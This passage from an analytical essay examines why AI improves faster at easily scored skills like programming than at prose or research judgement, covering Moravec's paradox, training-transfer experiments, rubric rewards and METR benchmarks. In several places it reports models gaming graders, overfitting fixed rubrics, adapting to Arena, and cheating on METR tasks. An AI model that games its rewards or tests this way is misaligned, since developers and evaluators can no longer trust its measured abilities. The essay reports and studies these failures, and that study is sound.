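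Spending more money also doesn't quickly produce good training material. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't especially difficult, but managing them and checking their work was. Contractors may secretly use a language model to do the job. Graders need repeated testing because models find ways to get a high score without doing the task. One founder said his company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to produce more tasks at the required quality.

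The spending is spreading beyond programming, but mostly to other work that a program can grade. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and coding tasks came first and are still the most plentiful, but that demand is growing fast for office tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. One founder said AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and office tasks are both. If AI gets much better at expense reports next year, that will be evidence that effort matters for easy-to-score tasks, but little evidence about whether effort could also improve AI's essays.

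Even in programming, developers have spent money mainly on the part that tests can check. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions might pass the tests but some are better designed, and that this difference is hard to grade. Where developers have no reliable grader, they can pay an expert for a good example and train the model to imitate it. This needs only one good attempt per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts and a way to judge which are better. Imitation is probably the most direct way to spend money on a hard-to-score skill, although it rarely takes a model far beyond its examples.

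### Moravec's paradox

Some tasks might be harder for machines for reasons unrelated to scoring or spending. The best-known claim of this kind is *Moravec's paradox*, the saying that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

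The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the saying is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has ever tested it. A test would require a sample of all tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for AI. Researchers have instead generalised from the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four boxes in this table.

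| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

If we sorted tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI, and each of the four boxes held 25 tasks, knowing how hard a task is for people wouldn't help us predict how hard it is for AI. But people rarely discuss the tasks that are easy for both, which programmers solve by the thousrand, or the tasks that are so hard for both that there is essentially no progress to discuss. If we ignore those two boxes, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for AI. The paradox would then look like a law of nature, even though it came entirely from the choice of tasks.

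Narayanan concludes that the paradox is about what AI researchers find worth working on. This explains why the pattern looks so strong, but it doesn't explain why web search became easy for AI and football didn't. By his account, researchers have found both interesting. If both attracted effort, the difference must come from something else, such as the tasks themselves or how much effort each received.

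Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, offers an evolutionary explanation for such differences. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to record at one byte each. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, so it can't specify the strength of each connection. It can specify only the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts. Evolution therefore improved the way brains learn, and each person has to do the learning.

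Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the billion or so seconds before a person turns 30. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing and far more data. So if people are still better at something, he reasons, the brain must have better methods for it. He expects the brain's best methods to be for skills that are very old and mattered a lot for survival and reproduction, because evolution had both the time and the pressure to improve them. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while mathematics and programming are too recent.

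Erdil thinks people misjudge how hard a skill is because they look at how much people differ at it. Chess seems harder than walking because a few people play it far better than the rest, while almost everyone walks well. He argues that a wide gap between typical and top performers after equal training suggests that evolution did little to improve the skill, and that AI will probably master it sooner.

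Erdil describes this picture as speculative, and part of it is close to circular. He takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as evidence that evolution found much better methods for them, then uses those methods to explain the poor performance. He acknowledges that this evidence isn't decisive. Narayanan's deeper objection is that reasoning may not be a separate, recent skill. The reasoning programs of the 1970s worked in narrow settings with fixed rules but broke down elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world needs common sense. If common sense depends on abilities that animals developed over hundreds of millions of years, then research judgement may be hard for AI for the same reason Erdil gives for walking.

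### What happened with computer vision

Computer vision is useful for comparing the two views because Narayanan and Erdil largely agree on the facts. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but Erdil says they couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people could until the 2010s. Narayanan dates the breakthrough to around 2012 or 2013, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly made programs much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning existed in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. The missing part was the use of graphics processors, chips that can do the huge number of calculations involved.

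Narayanan sees this as a warning against calling any task inherently hard. Someone who relied on the paradox in 2010 would have expected vision to resist AI for a long time, and would soon have been proved wrong. Erdil's best reply is that recognising cats took some sixty years longer than multiplication because it needed far more computing. Both points are sound. Researchers might have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years if they had tried graphics processors sooner, but even great enthusiasm in 1988 would not have produced the chips of 2012.

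Progress in computer vision had to wait for better hardware, even though recognising objects is easy to score. Once people have labelled a set of photographs, a program can check any number of answers against the labels. The case therefore can't show whether effort would close the gap between programming and hard-to-score skills.

ARC-AGI-1, another visual test, is a clearer example of the same pattern. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find fairly easy. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, used it as a rare example of a measurable task on which people still beat AI. OpenAI's o3 model reportedly scored 92% on a public set of puzzles, but at about $2,900 per puzzle, while the essay's author could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since verified a 98% score for Google's Gemini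 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per task. The puzzles were easy to score, and AI caught up quickly once developers were competing on them.

Erdil's evolutionary argument doesn't explain why AI would master programming before prose or research. He expected AI to take over software engineering, the abstract parts of scientific research, and novel writing early, because all of them are recent skills by evolutionary standards, and to take longer to replace plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He thinks programming differs from research mainly in its supply of good data, and that developers can probably make up the shortage by paying people for examples and generating artificial ones. So although Erdil defends real differences in difficulty, his view of programming and research is fairly close to the effort explanation.

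Narayanan, who doubts those differences, comes closer to the structural explanation. He raises the possibility that AI can't become as good at legal reasoning as at chess because it can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on each. So someone can reject Moravec's paradox completely and still expect hard-to-score skills to lag.

### When every skill needs its own training

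Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist doubted that AI would take over her work soon. She had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that classifying images is "a textbook deep learning problem" and that training a model to do it would be easy.

Patel thinks the researcher was right about the task but missed what makes the biologist valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so a model trained for one might need new training for the next. The biologist's day also includes many other tasks that depend on judgement and knowledge of her workplace, and these tasks change from day to day. She can learn a new one from a few words of explanation, but it isn't worth building a separate training process for each.

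Suppose a job involves 100 such skills and each skill needs 100 training tasks costing $200 apiece, the bottom of Barber and Denain's usual range. Training a model for that job would cost $2 million, and some of the tasks would become useless as soon as the laboratory changed its methods. Companies would pay that for a job that millions of people do in the same way, but not for one done in only one laboratory.

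A third possibility, different from the effort and structural explanations, is that developers must pay for each skill separately. Extra money buys good grading of the AI's work and produces a real skill, but developers must spend it again for the next skill, so no single change of priorities closes the gap. Identifying macrophages could lag behind programming for decades even though an expert can score it at a glance.

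It also suggests that programming leads partly because a programming language works the same way in every company, so developers can train a model once and sell it to millions of customers. The parts of programming that vary between companies look more like the biologist's slides. One example may be the code OpenAI uses to serve its finished models, which its agents usually failed to write.

Patel takes AI companies' behaviour as evidence that models won't soon learn new skills on the job. He argues that if the companies expected this, they wouldn't spend so much on teaching models to use particular programs in advance. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the recent progress on benchmarks to "billions of dollars" paid to experts for questions, answers and examples of reasoning. Millidge's account supports the idea that developers' effort improves results, but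 it also suggests that each gain requires a lot of effort.

A simpler explanation for the companies' behaviour is that they have products to sell now, and a model that can already use a spreadsheet is more useful to customers than one that still has to learn how. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach models common tools such as web browsers once, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

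Mercor is betting that companies will pay for that specific training. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announces $750 million in funding and predicts that every job will need its own agents. He says businesses can start from a freely available model and train it further for a fraction of what leading AI companies spend. According to 茄子, Mercor expects AI model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from about 91% in the first half of 2026. These forecasts are a supplier's hopes, but they fit a future in which much training happens one workplace at a time.

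The strongest reply to Patel is that AI could do this training itself. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader imagines thousands of agents working for customers, noticing which skills they lack, and building environments to learn them. The agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill and still learn it faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. The reader also suggests that models might get good enough at taking notes and adapting to a new workplace that they wouldn't need retraining for every small task.

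If that happened, excellent coding agents could make the macrophage problem much cheaper to solve, since building an environment is largely programming. Good environments would still be hard to build. One researcher told Barber and Denain that AI-written copies of websites are often too buggy to be useful, and an agent that designs its own tests can make them too easy. The comment also gives winning a war as an example of a skill this method couldn't teach, because nobody can send 1,000 copies of an AI into 1,000 different wars. Choosing a research field's direction for ten years would be hard to teach for a similar reason, since the field has only one history.

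## Does training on checkable tasks improve hard-to-score skills?

Training on checkable tasks improves some hard-to-score skills, but in experiments so far it has improved them less than training on those skills directly with an imperfect grader. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models writing short answers.

Strong transfer from checkable tasks to hard-to-score skills would shrink the gap between programming and those skills without anyone paying experts to grade outputs. If transfer is weak, developers will have to train each hard-to-score skill directly, and their progress will depend on how good a grader they can build.

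### Separating the task from the grader

Developers usually train models on maths with a verifier and on conversation with a reward model. If a model writes better after the second kind of training, either the tasks or the grader could be responsible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. They trained it in eight ways, each time with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts.

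Some prompts were competition maths problems. Others were questions with known answers from many fields, mostly science and engineering. The rest were open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. A verifier compared the model's final answer with the known one, while the reward model scored the whole response without a correct answer for comparison.

The conversation scores below come from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for answer length. The programming scores come from HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems with tests.

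| Training prompts | Grader | Maths (MATH500) | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half many fields, half chat | Verifier, then reward model for chat | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 |
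| Half maths, half chat | Verifier, then reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Maths and programming scores improved by similar amounts whatever the training, but conversation scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points to the conversation score when the prompts were maths problems, but 12.7 when they came from many fields. With the reward model as the only grader, the score kept rising as the prompts became more open-ended. Yin and colleagues conclude that the largest gains in conversation need both a reward model and open-ended prompts. They think this is because responses to a competition problem differ in little besides the final answer, so a reward model has few other qualities to reward.

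Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. Other researchers had used a verifier to train General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size, on 46 times as many questions, and it scored 30.3 on conversation.

Maths training alone raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, but much of that gain may have come from learning to finish an answer rather than from strong transfer. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, a quarter of the starting model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training.

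The experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, supports this reading. Maths training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. The gain from maths training was 17% of the gain from chat training, compared with 45% for the Qwen model. Leading AI models have also been trained as assistants, so the Llama result is probably the better guide to how much more they could gain this way.

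Transfer from chat to maths was much stronger. The model trained only on chat scored 79.2 on MATH500, almost as high as the one trained on maths, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. The training may also have brought out abilities the model already had, since a shorter run with 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the maths gain and all of the programming gain. Conversation, however, kept improving with more prompts and training. The model trained with a verifier still did better on the hardest maths, scoring 14.3% on recent problems from a difficult American competition, against 11.7% for the model trained on chat.

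Training on checkable tasks can also undo some progress in conversation. When the researchers trained a model on chat and then on maths with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. They ran most versions only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but repeating one version changed its AlpacaEval score by only 1.5 points.

### Why transfer differs between models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 47,000 maths examples improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on other tasks, including some that don't test reasoning. Training models to imitate worked solutions often made them worse at those tasks.

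That result doesn't hold for every model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on maths problems from the same collection. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved the Qwen model's programming, but didn't improve its scores on every task.

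Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating an answer as two choices. The model first picks a strategy, z, for the problem x, and then uses it to write an answer, y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Training makes the strategies that worked on the practice problems more likely, including on new tasks that the model represents in a similar way. In a simplified version of the theory, the trained model uses only a favoured set of strategies, S, in the same proportions as before. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new task, and π₀ gives the old probabilities, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

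π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Suppose someone asks a model why an experiment failed. It lists possible causes 50% of the time, examines one cause in depth 30% of the time, and questions whether the experiment was worth running 20% of the time. Suppose maths training then eliminates the third strategy and keeps the first two in the same ratio. The chance of a useful answer rises from 30% to 37.5% if only the in-depth examination would help, but falls from 20% to zero if the right response was to question the experiment.

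The researchers compared 16 answers per question before and after maths training and found some evidence of this narrowing. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers, so training also made some rare or absent strategies more common. The theory broadly fits these mixed results, but to predict how maths training would affect research judgement, we would need to know which strategies good research judgement uses.

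### Ways to score open-ended work

One way to train open-ended skills directly is with rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used OpenAI models to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, with a good reference answer as a guide. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded each attempt. In one version, the reward was

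r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose advice about chest pain tells the patient to call an ambulance (essential), uses plain language (optional) and avoids suggesting that they wait (a common mistake), but doesn't ask when the pain began (important). It would earn 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

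Letting GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked slightly better. Using the same generic rubric for every question worked worse because it missed what each question required.

Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as human-written ones. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, and training with the model's rubrics gave 35.9%. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Training a model to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%. A good answer may therefore be more useful for writing a rubric than as an example to copy, because the rubric can be used to score any number of new attempts.

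A model can still game a fixed rubric, as it can other biased graders. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short fiction. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

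They solved this by adding a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model could overdo the last one. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs. A story that wins five of its seven comparisons on a criterion scores 5/7 on it. This method needs no human grades during training and no stronger model, because it relies on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one.

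When Motwani and colleagues used absolute scores instead of comparing stories, the trained model's win rate against the starting model on one fiction test fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, the same change made little difference. They think this is because medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than whether a story has a clear plot.

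Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoided using a model as a grader during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrote reference answers, listed their key points and picked out keywords for each. A program then checked how much of each keyword sequence appeared in the right order in the trained model's answer. For one key point, the score was

length of longest shared sequence / length of the longer sequence

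For example, if the reference keywords are "refund, 14 days, receipt" and the answer gives "receipt, refund, 14 days", two of the three are in the right order, so the score is 2/3. The program averaged these scores across key points, then combined the average with automatic checks of style, such as length and formatting.

Keyword order was essential. When the researchers rewarded the model for including keywords in any order, it wrote extremely long answers to fit more of them in, and its average score on five open-ended tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The full method could still penalize an original answer for leaving out the reference's keywords, so it seems better suited to standard advice than to fiction or new ideas.

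Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned writing into a judging task in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They showed a model two answers to the same request and rewarded it for picking the one that existing preference data marked as better. A program could check the choice, but the check could be no more reliable than the preference data.

The model got better at writing answers as well as judging them, so a checkable exercise directly improved an open-ended skill. But its answers became very short unless the researchers also included a little reward-model training. The benefit also depended on the starting model. A model that already reasoned at length before answering gained 3.29 points over ordinary reward-model training, while a model without that habit gained only 0.50. Part of the larger gain came from different training prompts, and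 with matched prompts it was 1.75 points.

### Who judged the improvement?

Only one of the four methods had people judge its results.

| Method | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics (Gunjal and colleagues) | Up to 31% higher on HealthBench than training with a simple 1–10 score | GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training grader |
| Changing rubric (Motwani and colleagues) | Preferred to the starting model's stories 70.5% of the time | Three professional annotators |
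| Keywords and style (Jiang and colleagues) | Average of 31.1 on five tests, against 28.8 with a reward model | Language models and automatic checks |
| Multiple choice (Zhang and colleagues) | Average of 40.76 on seven tests, against 37.47 with a reward model | Mostly language models |

The HealthBench result is the most vulnerable to shared bias, because GPT-4o-mini could reward the same mistakes in training and in the test. Doctors wrote the test's criteria, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The trained models also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test that needed no judgement of quality, but that is weak evidence that their medical advice got better.

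The human evaluation of short fiction is stronger evidence. Three annotators each made 500 comparisons and agreed unanimously on 70.8% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. They preferred the trained model about as often as GPT-5.2 did on a separate set of prompts, where its win rate was 73.9%. The judges differed more on another fiction test, where the trained model won 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus.

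But the annotators compared the stories with ones the same small model wrote before training, not with stories by human authors. When GPT-5.2 judged, the trained 4-billion-parameter model still lost 72% of comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that hadn't received this training. The experiment shows that training without a verifier can improve fiction, but not that it could produce an excellent novelist.

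Gunjal and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, used stronger models to write the criteria or reference answers for weaker ones. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to use, so it would have to rely on experts or on the model's own judgement. Motwani and colleagues show that a model's own judgement can work, with win rates rising from 54.6% for their smallest model to 75.2% for their largest. But their judge did not improve during training, so it could only reward qualities that the starting model already recognised.

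Training both kinds of skill together seems to cost little, at least in small models. Jiang and colleagues compared models with the same total number of training prompts:

| Training prompts | Maths average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 maths | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 open-ended | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Replacing half the maths training with open-ended practice kept the full maths gain and achieved nearly all the open-ended gain. Preparing the open-ended training data cost $21.36 in GPT-4o-mini fees. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. These results support the effort explanation for basic conversational skills, which improve a lot with a small amount of suitable training. They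 don't show what it would cost to improve a model that already writes well.

### Anthropic's bet on broad training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects transfer to grow as reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task. He explained why in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a much broader sample of internet text and could do tasks nobody had specifically taught it. Amodei sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic aims to train on enough different tasks that the model can handle new ones, rather than teach every skill separately.

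The small-model experiments provide only weak evidence about this bet. With a verifier, training on questions from many fields produced a conversation score only 5.2 points higher than training on maths alone, and using 46 times as many questions didn't increase the advantage. But all those questions had short, checkable answers, so they may be a poor test of training on a much wider range of work.

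Amodei was less sure about hard-to-score skills than about programming. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected AI to do coding from start to finish within one or two. His "fundamental uncertainty", even over long periods, was about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that AI companies had a reliable way to get there.

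Patel suggested that if Amodei really expected models to generalise, he wouldn't need to distinguish between checkable and uncheckable tasks. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. In the bad outcome he described, AI masters all the checkable tasks and many of the improvements carry over, but it still lacks some uncheckable skills. He gave no measurements of how much carries over. His doubts deserve more weight than his confidence because he has a commercial interest in optimism about his company's models.

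Patel also pointed out that weak transfer could hold back AI's progress in software engineering, since part of that job is hard to score. Amodei didn't think writing memos about a company's grand vision was part of a software engineer's job, but he agreed that writing design documents was.

### From short answers to research judgement

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Larger models might transfer skills better, but the little evidence on size is inconclusive. When Yin and colleagues repeated some of their training with a model twice the size, at 8 billion parameters, chat training beat maths training on AlpacaEval by 28 points, compared with 31 for the smaller model. This is only weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

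Yin and colleagues also trained only on short tasks, with single responses of at most 3,072 tokens, roughly the length of a magazine article. They didn't study long tasks in which a model uses tools. A judge can read two short responses in full and pick the better one, but can't compare two research projects that way before either has produced results.

Preference scores are also a weak stand-in for research judgement, partly because judges disagree. Even in creative writing, where judges can read the whole work, Motwani and colleagues cite only moderate agreement among experts, about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

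Motwani and colleagues propose extending their method to research by dividing a project into stages, but they haven't tested this yet. A model would first practise finding sources and be graded only on that. It would then practise combining them, and finally writing a report, with new criteria at each stage. This might help agents like those in the NeurIPS experiment, which settled on a method too early. But a model could learn to carry out every stage well and still be poor at deciding which question is worth months of work.

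## How can the two explanations be told apart?

No evidence so far clearly distinguishes the effort explanation from the structural one. Developers put the most effort into skills they expect to improve, and they have good reason to expect improvement where work can be graded easily and reliably. Programming has had both a lot of effort and such grading. If AI is better at programming than at prose, either advantage could be the reason.

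Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. Here, a company's interest in a skill and the ease of scoring it can each affect the other, because a company that cares about a skill can also pay for tests and rubrics that make it easier to score.

METR's time horizons are an example. Most of its tasks lasting between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection whose task descriptions are all public. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could use those descriptions to generate similar tasks or buy them from a supplier. Most of the tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, skills that OpenAI has publicly said it targets. This doesn't show that any company trained for METR's chart. But if one did, the training was practical because a program can grade the tasks, so a steep rise on the chart fits both explanations.

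### The missing experiment

A company could settle much of the question by spending the same amount on programming and on a hard-to-score skill, then comparing AI with human professionals at both. Let P(x) be the percentage of programmers that AI outperforms after a company spends x on programming, and let R(x) be the same percentage for researchers and research judgement. If the company actually spends p on programming and r on research judgement, the gap is

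P(p) − R(r) = [R(p) − R(r)] + [P(p) − R(p)]

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to effort, which is how much research judgement would improve if it had the same budget as programming. The second is the structural part, which is the gap that would remain if the budgets were equal.

Suppose AI outperforms 80% of programmers after a company spends $1 billion on programming, but only 30% of researchers after it spends $100 million on research. If spending $1 billion on research would raise that 30% to 45%, effort accounts for 15 points of the 50-point gap and structure for the other 35. If spending $10 billion would raise it to 80%, the company could close the gap, but only by spending ten times as much on research as on programming. Both explanations would then be partly right, and it would be most useful to know how much closing the gap costs.

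The split also depends on when someone measures it. If AI outperformed only 40% of programmers when the programming budget was $100 million, the structural gap at that level of spending was 10 points. It grew to 35 because extra money improved AI's programming more than its research. An experiment with small budgets could therefore miss a large structural difference.

No leading company appears to have published such an experiment. The training experiments on small models come closest, since some used equal numbers of maths and chat prompts, but they covered only short answers.

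### When effort and scoring don't go together

The next best evidence comes from skills that received a lot of effort despite poor grades, or little effort despite good ones.

| | Easy to score | Hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | Programming and competition mathematics: rapid progress | Quality of chat assistants: popular products, but no good comparison with people |
| **Low effort** | Reading analogue clocks: far below people in 2025, then a rapid rise | Literary fiction: probably behind, with no convincing measure |

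Both explanations predict that AI will do well at programming and lag at fiction, so neither skill helps us choose between the explanations. Clocks and chat are more informative.

Reading a clock is very easy to score. A program can draw a clock showing a known time and check the model's answer against that time, so practice material costs almost nothing to produce. In September 2025, the best model on ClockBench, a test with 180 clocks, scored 13.3% and GPT-5 scored 8.4%, while people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Evidently, an easy-to-score skill can lag far behind if nobody works on it.

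The lag then shrank quickly. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the best model's score as 50.1%, nearly four times the figure from September. We would expect this if developers noticed the problem and had an easy way to train models on it. But no developer seems to have said whether it trained on clocks, and the improvement might be a side effect of generally better vision.

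Vision may also have held the models back for reasons unrelated to effort or scoring. An undated leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* ranks one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL first, at 39.4%, while the version trained to reason at length before answering scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro 11.1%. Long written reasoning greatly helps with code and mathematics, but apparently didn't help here. ClockBench hypothesizes that the task requires reasoning about the image itself. METR has found a similar weakness on computer tasks that depend on vision, where models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

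Other easy-to-score skills have also improved quickly once somebody built a benchmark for them. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs, success rose from 12% to about 66%, according to Stanford HAI. Scores rose even more sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, ARC Prize scored the best model at 0.5% or less. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, achieved with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. On ARC Prize's standard setup the model scored 62.7%, which is still at least 62 points above the best score six months earlier.

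These cases suggest that effort quickly improves easy-to-score skills. To show that ease of scoring makes the difference, we would also need to see the same effort fail, or work much more slowly, on a hard-to-score skill.

Chat assistants are the nearest thing to such a case, because companies have trained them on human preferences for years. A popular way to compare them is Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model rated d points above another should win a fraction

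1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. In March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. A 25-point lead means winning 54% of the time, so voters barely preferred the first company's model to the fourth's.

Close ratings could mean that all four companies are improving at the same pace, or that voters can no longer see the remaining differences. The ratings don't measure how the assistants compare with a good human writer or adviser, because no people compete on Arena. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high position may partly reflect adaptation to Arena instead of general ability. This is an example of a biased grader, a problem that more effort could make worse.

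*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes a model that led on most tests with objective answers but fell behind competitors in subjective evaluations. Training with verifiers may have improved only the skills that verifiers can check, or OpenAI may have cared more about the objective tests that year.

Chat is also easier to grade than some other hard-to-score skills. A vote takes a minute or two and costs almost nothing, so the grades are poor only because people disagree and votes can be gamed. Grades for a research programme have those problems and are also slow and expensive. Even if spending had clearly made chatbots better writers than people, it might improve research judgement much less.

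### Looking for a pattern inside METR's tasks

Another approach is to rate many tasks on how easy they are to score and how familiar they are, then see which rating predicts AI's success. In 2026 a researcher tried this with METR's longer tasks, putting GPT-5.4 inside each task's computer environment and asking it to rate about 25 features, most of them yes or no. These included whether the agent could check its exact score with little effort while working, whether it could improve the score in small steps, whether the task resembled those that leading models had probably trained on, and whether the agent could succeed without any new ideas.

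Longer tasks are harder, so the researcher first removed the effect of length. For each task and model, the quantity of interest was

d = s − p

where s is the model's actual success rate and p is the rate that its fitted time-horizon curve predicts from the human time. If the curve predicts 50% and the model succeeds in all six attempts, d is 50 percentage points. The researcher averaged d across four models, two from Anthropic (versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). If cheap checking helps, tasks that allow it should have a higher average d than tasks of the same length that don't.

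The study found almost no sign of this. The researcher had named three combinations of features in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other features, only one was significant in the expected direction: whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was barely significant, and on only one of the study's measures.

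This is weak evidence against the structural explanation, because every task was software work that a program could grade. The ratings separated tasks where the agent could see its score from tasks where it couldn't, but a developer could have used any of them for training. The study had nothing comparable to an essay or a research proposal, so it could miss the effect even if AI does learn skills faster when a program can grade them.

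It is also weak evidence against the effort explanation, because GPT-5.4 had to guess whether a task resembled other companies' training material without access to their records or budgets.

The measurements were also noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the fitted curve is very sensitive to how models do on the easiest ones. Errors in the curve and in the human times directly affect d. If a slow tester needs eight hours for a job that most would finish in four, an AI that completes it will seem to have done surprisingly well. METR also gives a zero to attempts that cheat, even if the model could have solved the task honestly.

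After reading many of the agents' attempts, the researcher still thought that AI was uneven across these tasks. The researcher's best guess was that agents do well when they know the right approach from training and when they can improve a solution in small steps. Whether they know the approach depends largely on what developers chose to train on, while whether they can improve in small steps depends largely on the task. A stronger study would add writing, planning and research tasks, measure how long humans take on each, and have several experts grade each answer.

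### Rebuilding whole programs

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. METR funded and helped develop the benchmark. The 25 target programs range from small utilities to tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

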